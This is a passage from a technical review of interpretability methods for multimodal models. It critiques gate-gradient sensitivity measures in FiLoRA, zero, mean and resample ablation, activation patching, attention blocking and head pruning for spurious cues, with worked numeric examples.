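| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

Core gate RS falls by 63% between the first and last rows, while spurious gate RS more than doubles. This is the strongest result in the paper, and a simple additive model would not easily produce it. If the groups only added their contributions to the margin between two labels, the derivative of the margin would not depend on the gate values. The derivative of the log-probability would still depend on the model's confidence, but for any given film, confidence would scale the core and spurious gradients by the same factor. So either the gated updates interact inside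 the network, or the average under each instruction reflects different films. With more than two genres, a change in which other genres have high probability could also contribute.

Because every layer uses the same gate, a signal can pass through two of a group's updates in succession and be multiplied by g each time, so that it contributes g²·u. The derivative with respect to g is 2·g·u, which is 2.5 times as large at g = 0.70 as at g = 0.28. These values differ by 0.42, which is the reported GMR for core gates on MM-IMDb, and the reported core gate RS falls by a factor of 2.7. This invented example does not establish what happens in the trained models, but it shows that gate RS can rise simply because the gate is further open. To the extent that this happens, GMR and gate RS are not independent measurements, and we should expect them to agree.

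Changes in confidence may exaggerate the rise in spurious gate RS. Suppose there are two labels, the proxy label is wrong for 32 of 100 films, and the model gives its training target a probability of 0.9 under either instruction. Suppose also that a spurious gate always has a slope of 0.4 in the margin. With the instruction to focus on core features, the true label has a probability of 0.9 for every film, and the average gradient is 0.04. With the instruction to ignore core features, the true label has a probability of 0.9 for 68 films and 0.1 for the other 32, and the average gradient is 0.14. Gate RS more than triples, although the gate affects the margin exactly as before. The same effect would also raise core gate RS, but core gate RS fell in the experiment, so changes in overall confidence cannot explain the whole reversal.

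The result also holds when the instructions are reworded. Core and spurious gate RS were 0.18 and 0.07 with fixed templates, 0.17 and 0.08 with paraphrased instructions, and 0.16 and 0.09 with compositional instructions, which combine several requests. This makes it unlikely that the instruction encoder just memorised specific sentences. Chung and colleagues call the variation minor, and core RS stays above spurious RS throughout, but the ratio between them falls from 2.6 to 2.1 to 1.8. Instructions that differ more from the training templates might weaken the effect further.

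The FiLoRA experiments also used Flickr30K, a dataset of photographs with captions. For a picture of a man in a hammock, an instruction to focus on meaning produced a caption about a man resting by the water, while an instruction to focus on appearance added the colours of his jacket and the green grass. GMR was between 0.39 and 0.43, and a standard measure of how well a caption matches its picture stayed at about 0.82. The captions show that instructions can control the output, but they are poor evidence of which features the model relies on. An instruction to focus on appearance changes what counts as a good caption, so a model that follows it will mention the jacket. In the genre task, the instruction changes only which evidence the model should use, and the correct answer stays the same.

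### Neutral instructions

Chung and colleagues also measured gate RS with neutral instructions, which express no preference between feature groups. They used three backbones for each dataset. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3n process text and images, and Qwen2.5-Omni also processes sound. AV-HuBERT models audio-visual speech, and AudioCLIP relates sounds, images and text.

| Dataset | Backbone | Core gate RS | Spurious gate RS | Core / spurious |
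|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| MM-IMDb | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| MM-IMDb | Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.27 |
| CREMA-D | AV-HuBERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| CREMA-D | AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.27 |
| RAVDESS | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| RAVDESS | AV-HuBERT | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.18 |
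| RAVDESS | AudioCLIP | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.09 |

The backbones differ in size and design, yet the ratio is below 1 for all three on MM-IMDb and above 1 for all three on CREMA-D. The team attributes this to the datasets, since posters are strongly associated with genre, while recognising emotions depends more on faces and voices. That is plausible, but the backbones for each dataset also share a training method and probably the proxy labels, which the team generated in advance. Similar profiles could therefore come from similar training.

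The profiles describe adapted models, so they do not show what Qwen2.5-VL relied on before FiLoRA. The training algorithm specifies a target for instructions that emphasise core features and for those that emphasise spurious features, but not for neutral instructions. The gates' behaviour under a neutral instruction may therefore depend on how the instruction encoder generalises from the other two kinds.

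The neutral results also conflict with the comparison of instructions above. That comparison does not name its dataset, but its figures for the instruction to focus on core features (0.184 and 0.071) match the main MM-IMDb results (0.18 and 0.07). Its neutral figures (0.112 and 0.098) should then match the neutral MM-IMDb profile, but that profile is 0.11 and 0.16 for the reference backbone. Averages over the three datasets don't match the comparison either, since the main results average 0.16 and 0.07, and the neutral profiles for the reference backbones average about 0.13 for both groups.

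The choice between these baselines affects the conclusion. With the 0.098 baseline, the instruction to ignore core features raises spurious gate RS by more than half, to 0.153, which supports the claim that sensitivity moves from core to spurious features. With the 0.16 baseline, the same instruction slightly lowers spurious gate RS, so the prediction becomes less sensitive to the core gates without becoming more sensitive to the spurious ones. The instruction to focus on core features has a larger effect with the second baseline, because it cuts spurious gate RS by more than half. The team argues that the balanced neutral values rule out the gating architecture as the source of the difference, but the neutral profile for MM-IMDb is not balanced.

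### What the groups learned

To test whether the grouping itself matters, Chung and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the trainable parameters:

| Grouping | Core / spurious gate RS | GMR |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning, as in FiLoRA | 2.47 | 0.42 |
| By module of the network | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| At random | 1.08 | 0.17 |

This control shows that not every set of gated updates produces the same asymmetry. The ratio of 1.08 is unsurprising, because when researchers assign parameters to the "core" and "spurious" groups at random, neither group should matter more than the other. The lower GMR is more informative, because training could have turned the random groups into a switch between the two kinds of target, but it largely did not.

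The control does not show what a semantically defined group computes. The loss rewards the model for producing the right target and, optionally, for moving the gates in the intended direction, but it does not depend on whether the appearance group uses the poster. The model receives the same film, including its plot, under both kinds of instruction. It could therefore learn to open one set of updates that predicts the true genre and another that predicts the proxy genre, using whatever evidence helps with each. The gradients could then follow the instruction as reported even if the second set drew partly on the plot.

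How likely this is depends partly on how the proxy labels relate to the true ones. They agree on 68% of examples in MM-IMDb, 61% in CREMA-D and 59% in RAVDESS. On those examples, both kinds of instruction have the same target, so only the remaining 32–41% and the optional gate term can distinguish the conditions. The team points out that the proxy labels clearly differ from the true labels, so the model is not just learning the original task. But the 68% agreement in MM-IMDb has two possible explanations. Poster design may really predict genre that well, or the model that produced the proxy labels may have used evidence it was supposed to ignore. For example, it might have recognised a famous film from its poster and recalled the plot.

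Another analysis by Chung and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. They counted the feature groups that each instruction activated, averaged the counts for each label and measured how much the labels differed. Spurious features alone separated the labels almost as well as core features alone when measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions, and did as well or better in several cases, mainly with 1,000 instructions on MM-IMDb and RAVDESS. Core features were consistently somewhat better when measured by the ordinary distance between the averages. These results describe the annotations, not a trained model's behaviour, but they suggest that a model could predict the labels fairly well from spurious cues.

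It is also questionable whether the proxy cues for the emotion datasets are spurious. Actors express anger and sadness partly through pitch and loudness, and the proxy labels for CREMA-D and RAVDESS emphasise pitch statistics and acoustic energy. The team's own annotations classify most audio features in all three datasets as core. Some low-level properties of a voice, such as a speaker's usual pitch, may have nothing to do with emotion. But a rise in pitch during an angry sentence is much closer to the task than the colour of a film poster, and a model that relies on it is not necessarily making a mistake.

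A different control would help, one that keeps the semantic groups and the instructions but replaces the proxy labels with arbitrary ones that agree with the true labels just as often. If gate RS still reversed with the instruction, the reversal would reflect a switch between two sets of targets. If the reversal disappeared, that would suggest the connection between the proxy labels and the poster matters.

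### What the gates leave out

Gate RS can miss most of a model's reliance on posters because the frozen weights have no gate. Suppose a dark poster adds 2 to the margin for "horror" through the frozen weights, and another 0.5 through the appearance update when its gate is fully open. The margin's slope with respect to the gate is 0.5, but the poster contributes 2.5 in total and still contributes 2 when the gate is closed. A spurious gate RS of 0.07 is therefore compatible with much greater reliance on posters.

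An update can also work against the frozen weights. If the appearance update contributes −2 when its gate is open, it cancels the backbone's use of the poster, and the prediction no longer depends on the poster. The slope is −2, which gives a gate RS of 2, so the appearance group would have a high gate RS even though the model's reliance on appearance is low. The signed gradient would show that the update opposes "horror", but only changing the poster itself would show why.

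Chung and colleagues describe gate RS as a measure of how strongly predictions depend on gate perturbations. But the actual instructions move the gates by about 0.4 on average, far enough that saturation can make the slope misleading. A direct test would set one gate at a time to its value under the opposite instruction and leave the others unchanged.

The paper's February 2026 abstract described "causal" shifts in feature reliance. The revised abstract of August 2026 describes them as "interpretable", which is easier to defend. The experiments intervene by changing the instruction while keeping the film the same, so they do support a causal claim about how instructions affect gates and gate gradients. A causal claim about reliance on plots and posters would also require changing the plots and posters.

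### How precise the figures are

The paper gives no error bars. On its checklist, the team answered yes to whether the paper suitably reports statistical significance, because the trends are consistent across datasets and backbones. That consistency is some evidence. The core gates had the higher gate RS on all three datasets in the main results, and a difference as large as 0.18 against 0.07 is unlikely to come from rounding. But consistency across datasets does not show how much the figures would vary if the team retrained the same model from a different random starting point.

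This uncertainty matters most for the small differences. Because the figures are rounded to two decimal places, a neutral profile of 0.13 and 0.12 on RAVDESS is compatible with any ratio from 1.00 to 1.17. For CREMA-D, one version of the paper gives a spurious gate RS of 0.10 and another gives 0.11, which alone lowers the ratio from 1.40 to 1.27. The GMR figures for RAVDESS also differ without explanation. The main results give 0.35 for core gates and 0.39 for spurious gates, but the later comparison gives between 0.42 and 0.44 for every backbone, which is too high to be an average of the two.

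More training runs would be feasible. One run takes 2–3 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, and the whole project used about 120 hours. Training each of the nine combinations of dataset and backbone twice more would take another 36–54 hours and give at least a rough idea of how much the results vary between runs.

### Removing the spurious input

Of the study's experiments, those that alter the inputs come closest to testing reliance on the cues themselves. Chung and colleagues removed spurious features from the input and recorded how often each model kept its original prediction. They also suppressed these features by increasing amounts and recorded the accuracy at each level. They compared FiLoRA with full fine-tuning (which trains all the weights), ordinary LoRA, and prompting alone. On all three datasets, FiLoRA's predictions changed less often than those of the alternatives, and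 its accuracy fell more gradually.

This supports the team's interpretation, because a model that depends less on spurious cues should change less when they are removed. It also helps address one objection to gate RS, since the test covers the whole model, including the frozen backbone. Stable predictions are not enough on their own, because a model that called every film a drama would also be perfectly stable, but the accuracy results help rule out that possibility.

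The comparison does not isolate the gates' contribution. FiLoRA also differs from ordinary LoRA in its grouped updates and instruction encoder, and its training uses proxy labels. Training on the same film with two different targets might teach a model to separate plot from poster even without gates. Crediting the gates would require comparing FiLoRA with an ungated LoRA model trained on the same instructions and proxy labels.

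The check also does not show that gate RS measures reliance on a particular cue. A model can be robust to the removal of spurious input whether or not its appearance gate controls the use of appearance. Testing whether the gate does so requires changing the poster and the gate together. Researchers could recolour a poster once with the appearance gate open and once with it closed, and compare the two changes in log-probability. If the gate regulates the use of colour, the recolouring should have less effect when the gate is closed. If both changes are the same size, the gate affects the answer in some other way, even if its gate RS is high. *GUIDE*, from the same team, also warns against treating the activity of a gated pathway as the use of one distinct concept.

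## Ablating and replacing internal components

Ablation switches off an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer, while activation patching replaces the component's output with the one it produced on a different input. Both measure the effect of a large internal change directly, so a nonlinear response does not distort the result as it can with gate gradients. The result can differ severalfold depending on what researchers substitute for the component's output.

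### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The three kinds of ablation replace a component's output with zero (zero ablation), its mean output (mean ablation), or its output on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). An invented model shows how much their results can differ. One of its components outputs 5 for a dark poster and 3 for a pastel one, and adds this number to the margin for "horror" over "comedy". Later layers always subtract 4 from the margin, because training has adjusted them to the component's usual output. The plot adds 1 to the margin for a horror film and subtracts 1 for a comedy.

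If all the horror films have dark posters and all the comedies have pastel ones, the margins are 2 and −2, and the model gives the right genre a probability of 0.88. With equal numbers of each genre, the log-probability of the right genre changes as follows (in nats):

| Replacement | Horror films | Comedies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.92 | +0.12 | −1.40 |
| Mean output (4) | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
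| Output from a random film | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Zero ablation removes both the information about the poster and a constant that later layers depend on. Losing the constant causes most of the damage. It shifts the margin towards "comedy" for every film, so the model even improves on comedies. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the differences between posters. Resample ablation sometimes gives a horror film the output of a pastel poster, which adds false evidence in addition to removing correct evidence.

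Zero ablation tests whether the answer depends on anything the component outputs. Mean ablation tests whether the output has to vary from film to film, and resample ablation tests whether it has to come from the right film. Mean and resample ablation are usually more informative about whether a model uses posters. Closing a gate in FiLoRA zero-ablates an update. If the appearance update shifts the prediction for every film towards "drama" by the same amount, closing its gate will change the model's answers even if the update contains no information about posters.

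Some components also never output zero in normal use. Later layers are trained on the outputs that do occur and may respond erratically to anything else. An average can be just as unrealistic. If a component outputs 2 for half of the films and −2 for the rest, its average is 0, which it never outputs. Resampling gives each component a value it does output, but it can still combine one film's poster activation with another film's plot activation, a pairing that no real film would produce.

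Li and Janson (2024) address this problem in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* by replacing the component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the optimal constant cannot increase the loss more than either of them on the data used to choose it. In the example above it is 4, the same as the mean. Any remaining increase in loss comes from holding the output constant and cannot be attributed to a badly chosen constant. The method requires a separate optimisation for each component, and the result depends on the films used for it.

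### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

The choice of output measure can also change which component looks more important. Suppose a model choosing among three genres scores "horror" 3, "thriller" 2 and "comedy" 0. Removing component A raises the "thriller" score to 3, while removing component B raises the "comedy" score to 2.

| | P(horror) | Log-probability change | Change in horror score minus comedy score |
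|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| A removed | 0.49 | −0.37 nats | 0 |
| B removed | 0.58 | −0.20 nats | −2 |

Log-probability ranks A higher because the log-probability of "horror" falls when probability shifts to any other answer, while the logit difference ranks B higher because it compares "horror" only with "comedy". The logit difference is the better measure for a question about those two genres, but it would miss a component that separates horror films from thrillers.

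Probability and log-probability always rank components in the same order on a single film, but their averages over several films can rank them differently. For example, if component X affects only one film, lowering the probability of the right genre from 0.90 to 0.60, and component Y affects only another, lowering it from 0.02 to 0.002, then X has the larger average effect on probability (−0.150 against −0.009), while Y has the larger average effect on log-probability (−1.15 against −0.20 nats). Averaging probabilities can therefore hide a component that matters only for answers to which the model already assigns low probability, while averaging log-probabilities can give those answers most of the weight.

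### Patching between two runs

The earlier three-run test, which copied a component's activation from the dark-poster run into the grey-poster run, is an example of activation patching. Researchers choose a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that changes the answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the original answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for that answer. When plot and poster are each sufficient, copying clean activations can detect both, but copying corrupted ones can miss both.

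The corrupted input should differ from the clean one only in the property under study. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOTICE, a patching pipeline for vision-language models (VLMs) built around this requirement. The team paired photographs with different labels, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked questions with two possible answers. They ran BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on both photographs and copied activations from the puppy run into the goat run. They then measured how much the probability of "puppy" and the logit difference between the two answers recovered.

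Earlier work on BLIP had corrupted images by adding random noise to their internal representations. Patching the feed-forward layers highlighted only the last layers when noise was used, but the middle layers when pairs of photographs were used. The team also used an image generator to repaint part of a photograph, for example to turn the sand under a seated man into a chair, and the results closely matched those from the pairs. They conclude that noise is unreliable, and cite research by Zhang and Nanda in which it produced misleading patching results in language models.

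The results from paired and repainted photographs agreed, which is good evidence that the noise caused the difference. Golovanevsky and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found middle layers important, but this is weaker support because many of those studies examined text-only models. One weakness of the pairs is that they are different photographs, so their backgrounds can differ along with the animal. The team argues that image encoders can cope with minor changes of context, but researchers studying spurious cues cannot assume this, because the context may be the cue. Two versions of one film poster that differ only in colour would be a cleaner pair.

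#### Answers from the image and answers from memory

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the image fixed and changed the question. They showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour "this strawberry" is, which calls for the image, or what colour a strawberry "usually" is, which calls for general knowledge. Accuracy on the second question ranged from only 17.7% to 55.7%, because models tended to report the colour in the picture.

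To find the responsible heads, the team copied each head's activation from one question's run into the other's and calculated a restoration score:

restoration = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

D is the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". Suppose D is 2 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "this strawberry" question. If copying one head's activation from the second run (the source) into the first (the target) lowers D to 0.5, the restoration score is (0.5 − 2)/(−4 − 2) = 0.25. The head accounts for a quarter of the difference, but the answer is still "red", so counting changed answers would miss this effect.

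The team selected the heads with unusually high scores in both directions and set their outputs to zero at the position where the model produces its answer. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the competing colour. The last column shows the largest effect that removing a single head had on memory answers.

| Model | Heads removed | Memory answers changed | Image answers changed | Strongest single head |
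|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 18.1% |

This is strong evidence that memory answers need these heads. If zeroing them had damaged the models in general, the image answers should have suffered too. The pattern also held on a second set of odd images, such as a snowplough clearing sand, where the same procedure changed 38–59% of memory answers and 4–14% of image answers, though with only 17 to 33 examples per model.

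Lietzow and colleagues also describe the heads as sufficient to restore memory answers, but their figures do not support this for single heads. Copying one head from the image-question run into the memory-question run changed the answer in 26.9–74.0% of cases. Copying one in the opposite direction, which tests whether a head can produce a memory answer, succeeded in at most 2.6% of cases.

The conclusion that vision is the "default" also depends on how the team chose the heads. They looked for heads that respond to a change in the question, so these heads may partly carry the instruction to use memory. When they kept the question fixed and changed the image, they found a partly different set of heads. Removing those changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of image answers. Image answers are harder to disrupt in these experiments, but in some models they still depend substantially on a small set of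 heads. The figures also cover only cases where a model answered both questions correctly, which were between 73 and 212 of the 467 objects.

### Blocking attention to the image

Attention blocking removes a route between positions in the input rather than a component. It can test whether a word in the response depends on information the model reads from the image while generating it. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave models a picture of a fruit and a maths puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit before solving the puzzle. Neither input helps with the other task.

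The team compared two ways of blocking. "Lazy" blocking stops only the position producing the next word from reading the image. Other positions may have read the image in earlier layers and can pass the information on. "Total" blocking stops every position after the image from reading it. The table shows how often the models named the right fruit.

| Model | No blocking | Lazy, at the fruit's name | Total, at the fruit's name | Total, during the preceding phrase |
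|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 69.5% |

Blocking the image did no harm during "The fruit in the image is" but a great deal of harm at the next word, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. For the two 7B models, total blocking hurt more than lazy blocking, as we would expect if other positions had passed on some of the information. Lazy blocking alone would therefore underestimate how much these models depended on the image.

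Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because a model can guess. With total blocking, LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "banana" for 62% of the pictures. Its accuracy was 15%, lower than the 19% it would have scored by always answering "strawberry", so its answers show little sign of the image. The Qwen models sometimes recovered in the next few words, when they could read the image again. They would deny that the picture showed a certain fruit, then describe the picture as a close-up of that fruit, and the automatic grader accepted this as correct.

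The smallest model did worse with lazy blocking than with total blocking, even though lazy blocking removes less information. Gupta and colleagues found that under lazy blocking it more often denied seeing a fruit or named something from the maths puzzle, such as money. Partial blocking can put a model in a stranger state than full blocking, so removing more information does not always reduce accuracy more.

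Other routes had different functions. When the team blocked the instruction just after the fruit's name, two models still identified the fruit, but the share of responses that answered the puzzle fell from 84% to 0.2% in one model and to 1.2% in the other.

#### Separate routes within one head

A single attention head can read from both the image and the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split each head's output into these two parts and gave each part a gate:

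output = g_image·O_image + g_text·O_text

Both gates are normally 1. Setting one to 0 removes what the head took from one kind of input and leaves the rest unchanged. For ordinary text, the team measures the change in the log-probability of the current word. For yes/no questions, it uses the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

If the image part of a head lowers the score for "Yes" and the text part raises it, the two routes conflict. This can happen when a model reports a nonexistent fork in a picture of a dinner table because forks are common in such scenes. The method finds heads with conflicting routes, picks those in which the text has relatively more influence, and turns down only their text gates. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on questions about whether an object is present from 81.4% to 87.7%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from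 52.8% to 34.2%.

Testing every route at every word would be slow, so the method uses gate gradients to select heads. Cheng and colleagues compared the gradients with the effects of actually removing the routes on 50 questions, with 32 heads for each. The correlation was 0.90 for image routes and 0.86 for text routes, far higher than in the robot models described earlier. For randomly chosen heads, it fell to 0.78 and 0.70. The gradients gave the right direction for both routes of a head in 86.7% of cases, so the method would misclassify about one head in eight.

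The improvement shows that what these heads read from text positions contributed to the errors, but that information may not have originated in the text. By the middle layers, text positions can also contain image information picked up in earlier layers, which is also why lazy blocking leaks. The kind of conflict may not matter much, since accuracy was 87.3% when the team suppressed only heads whose image route supported the answer and 87.5% when it suppressed only heads whose text route did.

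### Removing components tied to spurious cues

An early example of this approach is *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), in which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used short text descriptions to label what individual attention heads contribute to CLIP's representation of an image, and found that some heads mostly tracked places. They then removed those heads' contributions and tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. Accuracy improved on the combinations of bird and background that CLIP had handled worst.

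That method needs a person to decide which heads track the background. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*, automated the choice for the vision-transformer heads that process images:

1. For each correctly classified image, find the 35% of pixels that best preserve the model's prediction when the other pixels take on the image's average colour. These pixels count as foreground.
2. Remove the background and measure how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the background effect.
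3. Set one head to zero and measure the background effect again. The head's score is the average amount by which the effect shrinks.
4. Remove the 16 heads with the highest scores.

The third step tests whether removing a head makes the prediction less sensitive to the background. This is more informative than an ordinary ablation, which would only show that the head matters for the prediction. The scores were also stable, with correlations above 0.9 between rankings based on different samples of images.

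On Waterbirds, removing the selected heads from InternVL2-26B raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2%. People defined the bird and the background in this dataset, so the result is independent evidence that the heads carried background cues. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 62.4% to 84.7% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. This gain is harder to explain because the misleading cue there is the person's gender, not the background.

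The procedure defines foreground as the pixels that preserve the model's own prediction. If a model recognises waterbirds by the water, the water can therefore count as foreground, and the procedure may fail to remove the heads that process it. Using human-drawn outlines of the birds would avoid this problem.

The published figures are also difficult to reconcile. The abstract of *CIGMA* reports that on three general image datasets, accuracy rose by 7.6–24.8 percentage points and background reliance fell by 79.5–88.1%. The supplement gives the background's share of the combined foreground and background effects as about 0.07 after pruning, which implies at least 0.34 before. But when Maliha and Hougen removed the selected heads from early, middle and late layers separately, the share fell by only 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018, and accuracy fell slightly each time. The heads would have to interact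 very strongly across layers for removing them together to lower the share by 0.27 and raise accuracy by a large amount.

#### Sparse features

A head or neuron may be too coarse a unit to remove. A sparse autoencoder provides smaller units. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and people can often describe what a feature responds to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found the features that influenced the classifier, judged which concerned gender, and set those to zero. Accuracy on data that balanced gender and profession rose from about 62% to 88%.

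This is close to the question about plots and posters, because people judged each feature by its meaning before removing it. However, the method relies on the autoencoder to separate the cues. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may still contain information about gender, and a feature with a clear description may also respond to other things. Later results have been mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that classifiers built on sparse features did not consistently outperform simpler ones built on ordinary activations. That study tested how well the features predict labels, so it does not refute the ablation result, but it is a reason to compare sparse features with simpler methods.

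### Compensation by the rest of the model

When researchers remove a component, later layers can partly make up for the loss, which is known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach it to cope with missing parts.

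Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied from one prompt to the next. Some of it comes from rescaling, because these models divide their final activation by a measure of its size before producing an answer. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a margin, the other components contribute 6, and the size is 10. The scaled margin is 0.80. Removing the head would lower it to 0.60 if the size stayed the same, but if the size falls to 9, the margin is 0.67, and the drop is a third smaller than expected. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

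Researchers can prevent compensation by holding all later components at their original outputs while they remove the head. This isolates the head's direct effect on the answer, but it also excludes any legitimate influence the head has through later layers. The direct effect is more relevant to what the head contributed in the original run, while ordinary ablation, with compensation allowed, is the right test of whether the model would still give the same answer without the head.

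Small effects from single components do not always indicate self-repair. Lietzow and colleagues removed a group of 21 heads from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and 85.5% of the answers that changed did not change when only one of those heads was removed, whichever head it was. Removing individual heads still reduced the margin for the memory answer, by between 0.2 and 1.7 across the models. Many small effects can add up to change an answer even when none is large enough to do so alone. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect.

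In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues learned a gate for every head in Llama 3 language models. They found that several small sets of heads could each perform a task, and that an individual head's role depended on its interactions with others. Even a model that clearly uses posters may therefore have no single list of "the heads for posters".

#### Components with several functions

One component often serves several features, so removing it can affect more than the intended cue. *From Heads to Neurons* argues that scoring neurons in isolation makes this problem worse in vision-language models that perform several tasks, and instead scores each neuron together with the attention heads relevant to a task. A group's label can also mislead. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) sorted the dimensions of CLIP's representation by whether images or text activated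 them more strongly. The images that most activated an image-dominated dimension had less in common, on average, than those that most activated a text-dominated one.

In subspace patching, researchers patch a single direction within an activation to try to isolate one function. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can switch on a pathway the model was not using. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first is 1 for dark posters and −1 for pastel ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond strongly if it changed.

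- Patching the whole activation from a dark poster into a pastel one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The prediction stays the same, because nothing depends on the first number.
- Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never has in normal use, and the prediction changes.

The second experiment seems to reveal a direction through which poster colour affects genre, but the model never uses it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs and what counts as an illusion. Patching the whole component as well provides a practical check. If only the narrower patch has an effect,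 the reason is probably a dormant pathway, although two real effects within the component could also cancel out.

### Interpreting small and large effects

If removing a component barely changes an answer's log-probability, the model can give that answer without it, at least on the inputs tested, though the component may still contribute when present. The result is more convincing if removing whole groups of components also has little effect, and if the same intervention clearly changes some other output. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, blocking the instruction had no effect on the fruit answers, but the maths answers disappeared, which confirms that the blocking worked.

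The sign of the effect also matters. *V-SEAM* (2025) used ablation and patching to find the ten most helpful and the ten most distracting heads for each of several kinds of visual question in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Removing both sets together could cancel out their effects and make it seem that neither set mattered.

A large drop after ablation shows that the answer depended on something in the component's usual output, but not what it was. To find out, Lietzow and colleagues translated each head's output into the words it directly favours. A few late heads had the colour shown in the image among their top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. Most of the other selected heads almost never did, although they had strong effects on the answer. The late heads seem to produce the answer directly, while the earlier ones seem to influence which information reaches them, a difference that ablation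 scores alone could not have shown.

A drop also needs to be compared with the effect of removing random components, because removing almost anything from a network can do some damage. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) identified heads that carry information from a pictured object to the position just before its name. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the name significantly more than zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) masked the parts of an image that prompt a habitual but wrong answer. This improved accuracy more than a matched random mask did on all five tasks and in both models.

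Comparison with random ablations can also greatly reduce the effect attributed to a feature group. When Yan and colleagues zeroed CLIP's 426 image-dominated dimensions, image classification accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.0%. Zeroing 426 random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%, so only 0.7 of the 2.6 percentage points were specific to the image-dominated group. The team trained its classifier after removing the dimensions, so the test measures how much information the remaining dimensions provide to a new classifier. A model that had already learned to use the missing dimensions might lose more accuracy.

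## Removing or corrupting the evidence in the input

Researchers can test a cue more directly than with ablation by editing the input, for example by recolouring the film's poster or deleting part of its plot, and comparing the log-probability of the answer before and after. This covers every route from the cue to the answer, including the frozen weights that gate RS leaves out, and requires no access to the model's internals. However, it is hard to remove one kind of evidence without changing something else that affects the output.

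### How GUIDE differs from FiLoRA

The method in *GUIDE*, like FiLoRA, adds one low-rank update per feature group to a frozen model. FiLoRA's gates depend on the instruction alone, while GUIDE's also depend on the model's current state:

g = σ(W_g[e; h])

Here e is a vector representing the instruction, h is the model's internal activation at that point, W_g is a matrix of trained weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. Two films can therefore get different gates under the same instruction, and the gates can change from word to word as the model writes a caption. Each gate varies independently, so several can be open at once.

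Training minimises

loss = −ln p(y | x, I) + λ · Σ H(g), summed over the groups

where H(g) = −g·ln g − (1 − g)·ln(1 − g) is the entropy of a gate. The entropy is 0.69 for a half-open gate and zero for a gate that is fully open or closed, so the second term pushes gates towards 0 or 1. The push is weak. With λ = 0.01, the value the team used, six half-open gates add only about 0.04 to the loss.

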